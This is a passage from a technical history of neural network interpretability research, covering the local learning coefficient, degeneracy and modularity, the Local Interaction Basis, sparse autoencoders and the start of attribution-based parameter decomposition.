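The two meanings differ in a deeper network. In f(x) = θ₂ReLU(θ₁x), the derivative with respect to θ₂ is ReLU(θ₁x), the hidden neuron's activation. The derivative with respect to θ₁ is θ₂x when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise, so it also depends on the weight after the neuron. Bushnaq said that the whole network can be treated as a single linear layer for tiny parameter changes, but agreed that this isn't the right approach in general and planned to build orthogonal features one layer at a time.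 Bushnaq also called the calculation a suggestive hint, not a derivation. The objection therefore stood, because the calculation gave a way to find independent directions but no reason to think that each would correspond to one meaningful property of the input.

### The local learning coefficient

Curvature is also an unreliable guide to breadth. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have zero curvature at w = 0, as does a loss that doesn't depend on w at all. *Singular learning theory*, developed by Sumio Watanabe, replaces curvature with a measure of volume. Let V(ε) be the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss is within ε of its lowest value. The *local learning coefficient* is

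λ = lim (ε → 0) of d log V(ε) / d log ε,

so V shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ as we lower ε. For a single parameter:

| Loss | Curvature at 0 | V(ε) | λ | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 2ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 2ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| w⁶ | 0 | 2ε^(1/6) | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| does not depend on w | 0 | constant | 0 | 0 |

If some parameters each contribute a squared term and the others have no effect, 2λ is the number of parameters that matter. In other cases it can be a fraction. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, explains why this is a better notion of dimension than the number of directions with nonzero curvature. (RLCT, short for real log canonical threshold, is another name for the learning coefficient.)

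A network with more *degeneracy*, the freedom to change its parameters without changing what it computes, has a lower λ. Researchers cannot measure V directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so they estimate λ by perturbing the parameters at random near the solution and recording how much the loss rises on average. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses refined versions of this estimate to study how parts of a transformer take on different roles.

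The theory also predicts which basin an idealized Bayesian learner will favor. Such a learner assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters and updates these probabilities on the data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that if two basins have the same loss, the one with the lower coefficient λ holds more of the probability once there is enough data. With n data points, a basin's probability is roughly proportional to n^(−λ), so a basin with λ = 1 gains on a basin with λ = 2 in proportion to n.

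Applying this to real training requires a further assumption, because gradient descent isn't Bayesian updating. In a discussion under *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, a post about why the Hessian had become less popular, a supporter of the theory argued that experiments and mathematics both show that the Bayesian quantities are highly relevant to real training anyway.

### Degeneracy as an obstacle to interpretation

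In May 2024 Bushnaq returned to the subject with a larger team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in two companion papers. The first, a theoretical paper titled *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), argued that degeneracy makes networks harder to understand because parameters that have no effect hide the ones that do. If one could describe a network in a way that stays the same when the parameters without effect change, its structure should be easier to see.

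The paper cites Filan's clustering experiments and the biological work on varying goals and connection costs, but not the modularity posts of 2022. Still, it derives the Hessian the same way as the basin-broadness post. Griffin coauthored the second paper, which says that Bushnaq had worked on the framework before anyone else joined. The 2024 work therefore very likely continued the earlier project, though neither paper describes its history that way.

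The theory needed two changes before it could describe a real network. Two networks can have equal loss but make different mistakes, and training often stops before reaching a minimum. So the team replaced the training loss with a *behavioral loss*, the average squared difference between the outputs of a changed network and those of the original. The original network has a behavioral loss of zero, so it is always at a minimum.

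The team also calculated λ at a chosen *loss cutoff* ε rather than in the limit ε → 0, because networks that differ only by a little noise should count as the same. They called 2λ(ε) the *effective parameter count*. For example, the loss 0.01w² + w⁴ behaves like w⁴ at cutoffs far above 0.0001 and like w² far below, so its effective parameter count rises from 1/2 to 1 as the cutoff falls. They left open how to choose the cutoff in general, but suggested that it should depend on the question one wants to answer.

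They then described three ways in which a network can be degenerate:

- The activations in a layer are linearly dependent. If two neurons always have the same activation, one can move weight from one to the other without any effect. Each such dependence frees one weight for every neuron in the next layer.
- The gradients passed back to a layer are linearly dependent. Some direction in the layer then has no influence on the output, so the weights that write to that direction are free, at least for small changes.
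- ReLU neurons are synchronized, meaning that they are on for the same inputs and off for the same inputs. Such a group acts like a linear layer, so one can mix its neurons together and undo the mixing in the next weight matrix. A group of s neurons generally gives s² free directions. Six neurons with six different firing patterns have 6, two groups of three have 18, and a single group of six has 36.

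A group with one neuron has one free direction, a rescaling that changes the network's Q-score but not its function. The team didn't expect this list to be complete.

### Why training might favor modules

The paper also gave a new reason to expect modules, one that requires neither changing goals nor a connection cost. It turns on whether free directions *interact*, meaning that a move along one of them changes whether another is still free. Compare two losses:

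| Behavioral loss | Parameters | Free directions at the minimum | Region of zero loss | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² | 3 (w₂ and w₃ have no effect) | 2 | a plane | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2 | 2 | a cross | 1 |

If the loss is w₁², changing w₂ and w₃ together by any amount leaves it unchanged. These two free directions reduce the parameter count from 3 to 1.

With the loss w₁²w₂², changing either parameter alone from w₁ = w₂ = 0 keeps the loss at zero, but changing both to 0.5 raises it to 0.0625. Because the two free directions interact, they reduce the parameter count by only one, from 2 to 1. If both parameters range from −1 to 1, the loss is below 0.0001 in about 5.6% of the square, compared with the whole square if the directions didn't interact. The interaction can't be detected from the Hessian at w₁ = w₂ = 0, since every second derivative is zero there.

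Suppose a network consists of two unconnected modules, with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and each handles its own part of the input and output. The behavioral loss is then a sum L₁(θ₁) + L₂(θ₂), which can't contain a product like w₁²w₂² with w₁ from one module and w₂ from the other. Free directions in different modules therefore don't interact, and as long as the connections between the modules stay at zero, the network has all the degeneracy of both modules combined.

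Useful modules usually have to communicate. Suppose that the second module reads some activations v₁, …, vₘ inside the first. A change in the first module may leave its own outputs alone but alter one of these activations, and so affect what happens in the second. Only changes that preserve every vᵢ are certain not to interfere with the second module's free directions. To count them, the team added a penalty to the first module's loss:

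L₁,C = L₁ + (1/n) Σᵢ Σₓ (vᵢ(θ₁*, x) − vᵢ(θ₁, x))²,

where θ₁* stands for the original parameters and n is the number of inputs. The penalty makes the low-loss region smaller. With more links, there are more constraints and generally fewer changes that satisfy them all. So if everything else is equal, a network whose modules share few variables should have more degeneracy and a lower learning coefficient, and training should be biased toward it.

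The argument requires everything else to be equal, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledged several ways it might not be. The calculation holds the connections between modules fixed, but there may be free directions that change those connections, and nobody had worked out how many. There may also be far more non-modular solutions than modular ones, so that the best non-modular solution has both a lower loss and a lower parameter count than any modular network. Some tasks may have no good modular solution. Modularity could also raise the parameter count in some way the argument ignores. The team knew of no compelling reason why non-modular networks would have such an advantage, but so few people had looked for one that this is weak evidence.

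The argument is also heuristic because it identifies free directions that can't interact but doesn't show that the remaining ones do. The remaining ones might interact very little in a densely connected network, in which case modularity would bring hardly any benefit. The paper includes no experiment comparing the learning coefficients of modular and non-modular networks. Bushnaq and colleagues mentioned neither the modularity argument nor the measure derived from it in the abstract of a version for a workshop at ICML, a machine learning conference.

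### A logarithmic rule for finding modules

The team wanted to know whether two weak links between modules are better or worse than one strong link. If the second module receives vᵢ through a weight wᵢ, a small change in vᵢ changes the squared error in proportion to wᵢ². When wᵢ is at or below √ε, the effect is too small to matter at the cutoff ε, so the link counts as absent.

A stronger link requires vᵢ to stay closer to its original value. The penalty term for vᵢ now has a factor of wᵢ² in front of it, so the mean squared change in vᵢ only has to stay below ε/wᵢ². This is the same as imposing the constraint at a looser cutoff. If a link of strength 1 removes γ degrees of freedom, a link of strength w between √ε and 1 removes

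γ(1 − 2 log w/log ε) = γ log(w/√ε)/log(1/√ε).

Links therefore add up by their logarithms, after one has divided each strength by √ε. With ε = 0.0001, √ε is 0.01:

| Strength w | w/√ε | log₁₀(w/√ε) | Share of a full link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.03 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 or less | 1 or less | counted as 0 | 0 |

Under the new rule, a link of strength 0.1 counts as 1 and a link of strength 1 counts as 2, so two of the weak links count as much as one strong link. The graph measures of 2021 added the weights, so the two weak links would total 0.2, a fifth of the strong one. The new rule penalizes modules with many weak links between them much more heavily.

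The comparison depends heavily on the cutoff. At ε = 0.01, links of strength 0.1 don't count. At ε = 0.00000001, each contributes 3 and the strong link contributes 4, so the two weak links together outweigh the strong one. Two researchers could therefore disagree about the same network's modules just because they tolerate different amounts of noise.

To find modules, the team suggested dividing the network's interaction graph to minimize the sum of these logarithms over all links between modules. They called the formula a rough approximation because it assumes that the constraints are independent, which they rarely are. The rule also requires a separate way to choose the number of modules, because putting the whole network into one module leaves no links between modules and makes the sum zero. The 2022 team had faced the same problem.

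### The Local Interaction Basis

An interaction graph needs nodes, and by now the researchers had given up on neurons for this purpose. In the second paper, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, chose new axes for each layer and tested whether modules appeared. They built the graph in four steps:

1. They applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each layer's activations. PCA finds orthogonal directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. They dropped directions with almost no variation and rescaled the rest to have equal variance.
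2. Working backward from the output, they calculated how each feature in the next layer responds to small changes in the current layer. The table of these derivatives is the Jacobian, and the team stacked the Jacobians for all inputs into one large matrix. They rotated the axes to line up with the singular vectors of this matrix, dropped directions that have no effect on the next layer, and scaled the others by the size of their effect.
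3. They measured the interaction between two features in neighboring layers with *integrated gradients*. This method averages the derivative of one feature with respect to the other as the activations grow from zero to their actual values, and multiplies the average by the value of the earlier feature. The strength of a link is the root mean square of this number over the data.
4. They took the logarithm of each link's strength relative to the weakest link needed for good performance. A standard clustering program, the Leiden algorithm, then looked for the grouping with the highest modularity score.

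The first step is essentially the orthogonal feature basis of 2022, and the second is new. Together they deal with the first two kinds of degeneracy. The researchers proved that in a network without nonlinear functions, the resulting features interact one to one, which is as sparse as possible, but they had no such proof for ordinary networks. The score in the last step is a form of the Q-score, but its edges now measure effects on actual data instead of the size of the weights.

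The method allows a layer at most as many features as it has dimensions. The researchers knew of the alternative, superposition, and of the results from sparse autoencoders, which assume it, but they chose to test the simpler possibility first.

### Two toy models and two language models

The first test was *modular addition*. A one-layer transformer receives two numbers x and y from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder of x + y after division by 113. Earlier work had found that transformers tend to solve this by representing x and y as sines and cosines of a few frequencies and combining these into waves that depend on x + y. Different frequencies shouldn't need to interact much, so a good method would ideally find a separate module for each frequency.

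Bushnaq and colleagues trained five such models from different random starting points. In one of them, the modules mostly matched the model's most important frequencies, 49, 38 and 36. But the researchers had picked this model as the simplest of the five, and had tuned the clustering program's resolution, which influences how finely it divides the graph, from the default of 1 to 0.5. The modules in the other models were less clear, and they concluded that their clustering method wasn't reliable. This is a weak result for a task in which the correct modules were known in advance.

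The new basis, whose main competitor was PCA alone, did somewhat better at describing single features. In the layer between attention and the MLP, PCA produced 14 features across the five models that seemed to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 for the new basis. But the new features weren't clearly more likely to represent a single frequency. Among the ten most important features in each layer, the two methods found about the same number of single-frequency features in four of the models, with a large difference only in the fifth, 13 against 5.

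The second test used small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each. Their accuracy was about 47%. Two layers of 60 features have 3,600 possible interactions, but 25 interactions between each pair of neighboring layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original.

The strongest interactions formed a chain of features that separated animals from vehicles. As a classifier for this distinction, the chain's last feature scored 0.932 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, almost as high as the whole network's 0.946. PCA spread the distinction over several directions. The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the feature's variance, so the feature might have had a second function. To check, the researchers set the feature to its average value for the correct category, and the network's accuracy rose from 47.6%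 to 54.6%. This confirms that the network uses the feature to tell animals from vehicles. But the correction also gives the network part of the right answer, so the test could have missed a less important second function.

The other two models were language models, and here the method failed:

| Model | Size | Interactions compared with PCA | Structure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 1 layer | fewer needed in attention in 5 of 5 models, in the MLP in 3 of 5 | modules that mostly match frequencies, in one selected model |
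| CIFAR-10 classifier | 2 hidden layers | fewer needed in every layer and model | a chain of animal-or-vehicle features |
| Tinystories-1M | 8 layers, 1 million parameters | fewer needed in all attention and MLP layers | no modules |
| GPT2-small | 12 layers, 85 million parameters | slightly fewer needed in some layers | no modules |

In GPT2-small, the first four features were easy to interpret, because a token's position in the text explained about 97% of their variance. PCA found much the same features. Most of the other features made little sense. One feature's strongest positive examples were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, and its most negative examples were mostly the token "cos", but neither pattern explained the examples in between.

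The researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in GPT2-small before the loss rose by 0.1, which they acknowledged was a fairly large rise. Even removing 95% of the possible interactions between two sets of 768 features leaves about 29,000. The results on Tinystories-1M were better, perhaps because the model is smaller or because the researchers could use more data to calculate its basis. They didn't repeat the GPT2-small test with more data. Even an improvement from 80% to 90% wouldn't have been enough for the detailed study of modules they had in mind.

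### Superposition as the suspected cause

Bushnaq and colleagues suspected that they had gone wrong by leaving out superposition.

The triangle network from the beginning of this history, with three features in two hidden dimensions, shows how badly the method can fail in this situation. Suppose that exactly one feature is present at a time, each equally often and with the value 1. The hidden activations are then the three corners of an equilateral triangle. Their variance is 1/2 in every direction, so PCA does not favor any pair of axes. When feature i is present, ReLU sets the other two outputs to zero, and the only nonzero row of the Jacobian is the arrow wᵢ. These rows are the same three corners, so the second step has no preferred direction either. The method returns two arbitrary axes, and at least one of them must mix features.

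This makes the diagnosis plausible, but the experiment couldn't show that superposition was the cause. The clustering had been unreliable even on modular addition, where the features were fairly clear. Another possible cause is that the method averages each interaction over the whole dataset. If a language model uses a different small set of interactions for each text, the average could look dense even though each computation is sparse. So the result is good evidence against this method, but hardly any evidence that language models lack modules.

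The researchers still had confidence in the wider framework and said they wanted to extend the method to allow more features than dimensions. Bushnaq pursued a related idea the following year with the independent researcher Brianna Chrisman and with Lee Sharkey, who had worked on the CoinRun agent in 2021. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) reasoned that if a network has many free directions for the training data as a whole, it probably has even more for any small part of the data, so they looked for directions in parameter space that matter for some inputs but not others.

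For each input, Chrisman and colleagues compared the network's output with its output on another input chosen at random, and calculated the gradient of the difference with respect to the parameters. They then learned a set of parameter directions, a few of which were enough to approximate each gradient. The number of directions can be larger than the width of a layer. On a toy network with five features in two dimensions, the method found five directions, one for each feature. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19%, which they attributed to interference between features that are present at the same time.

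## Sparse autoencoders and the turn to learned features, from 2022

When Bushnaq and colleagues suspected in 2024 that superposition had made the Local Interaction Basis fail, other researchers already had a method designed to handle superposition. *Sparse dictionary learning* describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, the dictionary, which can contain many more directions than the layer has dimensions. The idea is older than interpretability. Bruno Olshausen and David Field proposed it in the 1990s as a strategy that the visual cortex might use, and others later applied it to word embeddings. The version that became common in interpretability uses a small neural network called a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE).

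### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An SAE takes an activation vector x from the network under study and processes it in three steps:

1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix M and adds a bias b.
2. ReLU turns the result into c = ReLU(Mx + b), the activations of the SAE's hidden units, which researchers call *latents*.
3. The decoder multiplies each latent's activation cᵢ by that latent's direction dᵢ, a vector of length 1, and adds up the results: x̂ = Σ cᵢdᵢ.

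Training leaves the original network alone and adjusts M, b and the directions to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σ cᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, known as the L1 penalty, which charges for latent activity at a rate α. The directions need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise make them longer and the latents smaller, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. (Rescaling neurons fooled the graph scores of 2021 in much the same way.)

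The penalty favors a few active latents because of the triangle inequality. The latents can't be negative and the directions have length 1, so Σ cᵢ is always at least the length of x̂, with equality only if all the active directions coincide. Any vector is therefore penalized least when it is represented by a single latent that points in its direction.

In the three-features network, suppose the SAE has three latents and no biases, and uses the arrows w₁, w₂ and w₃ both as the rows of M and as its directions. The encoder then computes the same thing as the network's output layer. If only feature 2 is present, the latents are (0, 1, 0) and the decoder returns the hidden activations w₂ exactly, for a total loss of α. A dictionary of the neuron axes would need four latents, one for each end of each axis. It would describe w₂ as 1/2 of one direction plus √3/2 of another, for a loss of about 1.37α.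 The SAE's loss therefore favors the three arrows, whereas PCA did not favor any directions.

This SAE still fails when features occur together:

| Features present | Hidden activations | Latents | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |

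A fourth latent pointing along (0.5, 0.87) would fix the third row. It would represent the pair with a penalty of α, compared with 2α for w₁ and w₂ at full strength. The larger dictionary is therefore better by the SAE's training objective, although the network has no separate weights for this pair.

The penalty also distorts the values of correct latents. When feature 2 is present alone and its latent has the value c, the loss is (1 − c)² + αc, which is lowest at c = 1 − α/2. With α = 0.1, the latent would be 0.95 instead of 1, an error that researchers call *shrinkage*.

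### The founding papers

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture published an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They started with artificial data so that they would know the right answer. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, added up about five of them at a time with random strengths, and gave the sparse autoencoder only the sums. For each true direction they then looked for the most similar learned direction.

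The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely over a nearly tenfold range of penalties, and with dictionaries up to eight times as large as the true set. This slightly surprised the team, because an SAE could in principle reconstruct the data well with the wrong directions.

The results were much less clear when the team trained SAEs on the MLP activations of a real model, a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters. They no longer had true directions to compare with, so they looked for signs that had accompanied success on the artificial data. One sign was the appearance of *dead* latents, which never activate, once the dictionary was larger than the true set. None appeared in the language model, even with 102,400 latents. Dictionaries of different sizes also disagreed, with an average similarity that never exceeded about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect match. The team offered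 this as very weak evidence that a model with a width of 256 might represent more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving the number, because people read too much into it, and strongly suspected that the team had not trained the SAEs for long enough.

Sharkey also supervised the follow-up by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They mostly studied the *residual stream*, the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to, in the language models Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Training a dictionary took less than an hour on one GPU.

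To score a latent, they had GPT-4 read passages that activated it and write a description. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activations on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The first five latents in one dictionary scored from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for one that mainly responded to the number 5. On average, the latents scored higher than individual neurons, random directions and PCA, especially in early layers, but the advantage was minimal by the last layer.

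The latents also affected the model's output. Removing one that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict a following "s". But the reconstructions lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) rose from 25 to 40. In the MLP layers, so many latents died that there were sometimes fewer live latents than neurons.

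Anthropic had been working on the same method in parallel. In October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, reported the most detailed study up to then, on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They had first tried to train models without superposition by forcing most neurons to stay off, but the neurons remained polysemantic.

They explained this with an example in which four contexts are equally common, each is followed by a different token, and the model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it responds to two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, even though nothing is in superposition.

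Towards Monosemanticity trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from an ordinary model, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and focused on one with 4,096. One latent in that dictionary responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. A team member rated samples of latents and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons.

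Replacing the MLP activations with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution to lowering the loss, and the largest dictionary preserved 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned that these percentages may overstate how well the method works, because explaining each additional part of the loss probably takes more and more features.

They also asked whether the latents described the model or only its training text. An SAE trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights learned many latents for single tokens, but the others made little sense. This suggests that training had created structure for the SAE to find, although *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar quality scores for random and trained networks. Interventions give better evidence. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on how the model uses them,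 so if turning up the Arabic latent makes the model write Arabic, that effect can't come from the text alone.

### What happened to the modules

At least two people from the 2021 teams, and probably three, helped develop SAEs. Sharkey and Braun had both worked on the CoinRun agent. The probable third is Cunningham's coauthor Logan Riggs Smith, who is very likely the Logan Smith whose team at AI Safety Camp had tried to cluster neurons. He appears as Logan Smith in the conference version by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024).

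But the SAE papers don't describe their work as a continuation of those projects. The interim report gives Anthropic's results on superposition as its motivation. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues builds on the interim report and on sparse coding in neuroscience, and cites none of the modularity work.

In Filan's 2025 interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey said that parameter decomposition combined Sharkey's own thinking, which came from work on SAEs, with Bushnaq's, which was about a foundation for decomposing networks. So the people who developed SAEs and the people who studied modularity overlapped and talked to each other, but the evidence suggests that SAEs and modularity research began separately.

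The 2022 team wanted to draw boundaries where little information crosses. An SAE instead learns new units optimized for sparsity. Its loss doesn't depend on how one latent affects another, and the result is a flat list of thousands of latents. Researchers no longer had to decide how many modules to look for, but they faced a similar choice of how many latents to allow.

Bricken and colleagues found groups among their latents by mapping the directions from three dictionaries with UMAP, a program that places similar vectors close together in the plane. The map showed tight clusters for contexts such as Arabic script and *base64*, a way of writing computer data as text. They also linked latents from dictionaries of different sizes if they had similar activations. The links didn't form a simple tree, because latents merged as well as split when the dictionary grew.

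These are groups of latents that resemble each other, which is different from a module. The parts of a module for adding numbers might have very different directions and activate on different tokens, while two latents for Arabic could be next to each other on the map without affecting each other. Cunningham and colleagues came closer to grouping latents by how they interact. Starting from a latent that predicts closing parentheses, they removed latents in the previous layer one at a time to see which removals weakened it, and worked backward to build a tree of causes. But each tree starts from a latent a researcher picked, so the procedure explains that latent and doesn't divide up the network.

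### Splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can add new features, but it also splits old ones into several, which Bricken and colleagues called *feature splitting*. Their dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

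They conjectured, optimistically, that the model has some ideal set of features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes each cluster with one latent. If so, finding the correct dictionary size matters less than it seems, because every size gives a valid description at its own level of detail.

The base64 latents support this view to some extent. One of the three preferred letters, another preferred digits, and the third responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The digit latent favored a digit as the next token much less than the other two did, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token. So the split reflects a real difference in the model's predictions. It also supports using SAEs in general, since researchers would probably not have thought to look for several kinds of base64.

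But splitting can continue past the point where the distinctions matter to the model. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, pointed out that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own latent. The loss even rewards this because, by the triangle inequality, no combination of latents can describe a vector at a lower loss than a single latent pointing in its direction. Lower loss therefore doesn't imply that the dictionary is closer to the features the model uses. In *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Sharkey gave the example of a network that treats all cats alike. Its activations might still differ for cats in different positions, so a detailed enough analysis would produce several cat variables where the network uses only one.

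Cunningham and colleagues varied the sparsity penalty to look for a natural best setting. Accuracy fell smoothly as sparsity rose, with no bend in the curve to mark one. They took this as some evidence that no single correct dictionary exists.

*Feature absorption* is a related problem. Suppose that every animal adds a direction a to the activations, and that cats also add a perpendicular direction c, both of length 1. With one latent for each direction, the sparsity penalty for a cat is 2α. With a single latent that points along a + c, it is √2 α, or about 1.41α, so the penalty favors learning that latent and leaving the animal latent off for cats. Researchers would then see a latent that responds to dogs, horses and sheep and label it "animal", even though it stays off for cats. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) lists absorption and splitting among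 the reasons to look beyond SAEs. Its second author, Logan Riggs Smith, had by then moved from SAEs to parameter decomposition.

### Describing activations without explaining them

An SAE also depends on its training data. Braun, Taylor and colleagues mention an experiment in which SAEs trained on texts of one length failed on activations from longer texts. They also mention evidence that a significant part of the effect on a model's output passes through the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that no latent describes, so a small error is not necessarily harmless.

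Ordinary SAEs also describe one place in the network at a time. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that dictionaries for different layers often contained latents with similar meanings and similar directions. The method counts these latents as separate features and doesn't show whether a later layer computed a new feature or just passed along an earlier one.

Sharkey considered this gap between features and computation one of the main problems. Even a perfect dictionary would list the variables a network uses without explaining how the network computes one from another. Sharkey had already written in a review of the interim report that SAEs offer no automatic way to summarize how features interact, that their features are probably too fine-grained, and that they don't satisfactorily handle attention heads that do several jobs.

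In the interview with Filan, Sharkey added an argument based on *feature geometry*, the arrangement of the directions relative to each other. The directions for Einstein, Munich and lederhosen might all be somewhat similar. If they were the basic units of the computation, it would be odd for them to have German-ness in common. Sharkey's explanation is that the network processes all German things in some of the same ways and so gives them a common component. On this view, researchers should find the computations first, and these would explain the geometry. Sharkey conceded that the computations might also have an unexplained geometry.

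### Training on what the model does

Braun, Taylor and colleagues tried to make SAEs learn only what matters to the model. Their *end-to-end* SAE puts its reconstruction back into the network and lets the remaining layers run. The loss no longer measures the error in the activations. It compares the model's predictions with and without the SAE, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

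KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ cᵢ,

where y is the original prediction, ŷ is the prediction with the SAE in place, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. A direction that varies a lot but has no effect on the output no longer deserves a latent.

One danger is that the reconstruction could lead to the right output by a route that the original model doesn't use. The team therefore tested a second version, which also penalizes differences in the activations of later layers. These are three SAEs for the residual stream in the middle of GPT2-small, whose normal loss is 3.139:

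| Training objective | Latents active per token | Latents in use | Rise in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both new versions needed at most about half as many active latents as the ordinary SAE to preserve the model's performance. Giving the ordinary SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data didn't noticeably narrow the gap. Directions in the new dictionaries were also less similar to their nearest neighbors, which suggests less splitting, and they scored no worse on automated tests of interpretability. However, training the new versions took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

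These results are strong evidence that ordinary SAEs use much of their capacity on distinctions that hardly affect the model's output. But the version that matched only the output learned quite different directions when trained from different random seeds, and the activations in later layers differed much more from the original ones. Many dictionaries can evidently produce the right output in different ways, so matching the output isn't enough to identify the features the model uses. Adding the later activations to the loss made the directions consistent again. The improved SAE still describes activations at a single point, though, and treats the layers after it as a black box.

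*Transcoders* address part of that problem. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of reproducing the input. The loss is ‖MLP(x) − x̂‖² plus a sparsity penalty. Its latents therefore link the layer's input to its output, and researchers can trace paths from one layer to the next. But the transcoder is a replacement with its own weights, and it may produce the same outputs on the training text through a different computation. Sharkey made a similar objection in the interview with Filan: methods based on activations don't necessarily capture the parts of the network that determine how it generalizes, so researchers should be less confident about the network's behavior on other inputs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later compared transcoders and parameter decomposition directly.

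### SAEs in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still lacked a good way to tell how well SAEs work. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) attributed this to how little is known about the true features of realistic models. They proposed choosing a specific task, using knowledge of the concepts it requires to build a dictionary, and comparing SAEs against that dictionary. This makes failures easier to detect, but it only works for tasks researchers already understand, and SAEs are appealing because they find things nobody expected.

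A 2026 finding by Arora and colleagues about MLP neurons, which need no extra training, strengthened the case against SAEs. The finding matters less for the residual stream. Cunningham and colleagues had found that its axes were no easier to interpret than random directions, so it has no ready-made units to use in place of SAE features.

Researchers have also scaled SAEs further, training them on activations from GPT-4, whereas by 2026 they had applied parameter decomposition to nothing larger than a small language model. The interpretability company Goodfire has called SAEs the most successful class of models so far for interpreting other models. Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq moved to Goodfire from Apollo Research in 2025 to continue working on parameter decomposition.

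## Attribution-based parameter decomposition, January 2025

In January 2025, five researchers at Apollo Research, including Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey, published *attribution-based parameter decomposition* (APD), a method for splitting a network's weights instead of its activations. Sharkey had the idea that a network's parameters might be a sum of directions, only a few of which matter for any one input. Bushnaq developed the theory that turned this into a problem of finding the shortest description.

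Braun and colleagues wrote that research on degeneracy in the loss landscape had directly inspired their work. A direction in parameter space is degenerate for some inputs if removing it has no effect on those inputs, and APD tries to find both the directions and the inputs. This statement does not link APD to the earlier modularity projects. Braun and colleagues cite Watanabe's theory but none of the 2022 team's posts, although they thank John Wentworth, who had mentored that team, for feedback.

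### The case for parameters

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* explained why Apollo researchers were moving away from activations. It distinguished features of the activations, which help describe patterns in a layer's activations, from features of the model, which the network's computations use. A method that examines one layer's activations in isolation tends to find features of the activations.

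Suppose a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read color and shape separately. An SAE with four latents does best with one latent for each kind of object, because then only one is active at a time. Latents for blue, red, square and circle would match the variables the network uses, but every object would activate two of them. The activations alone don't show which description is right, because that depends on what the later layers do.

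In another example, ten ReLU neurons together approximate x². The next layer reads only one direction in this ten-dimensional activation space, the one that adds up to x². PCA or an SAE would probably return several other directions, which might even look meaningful because they are all involved in the same task.

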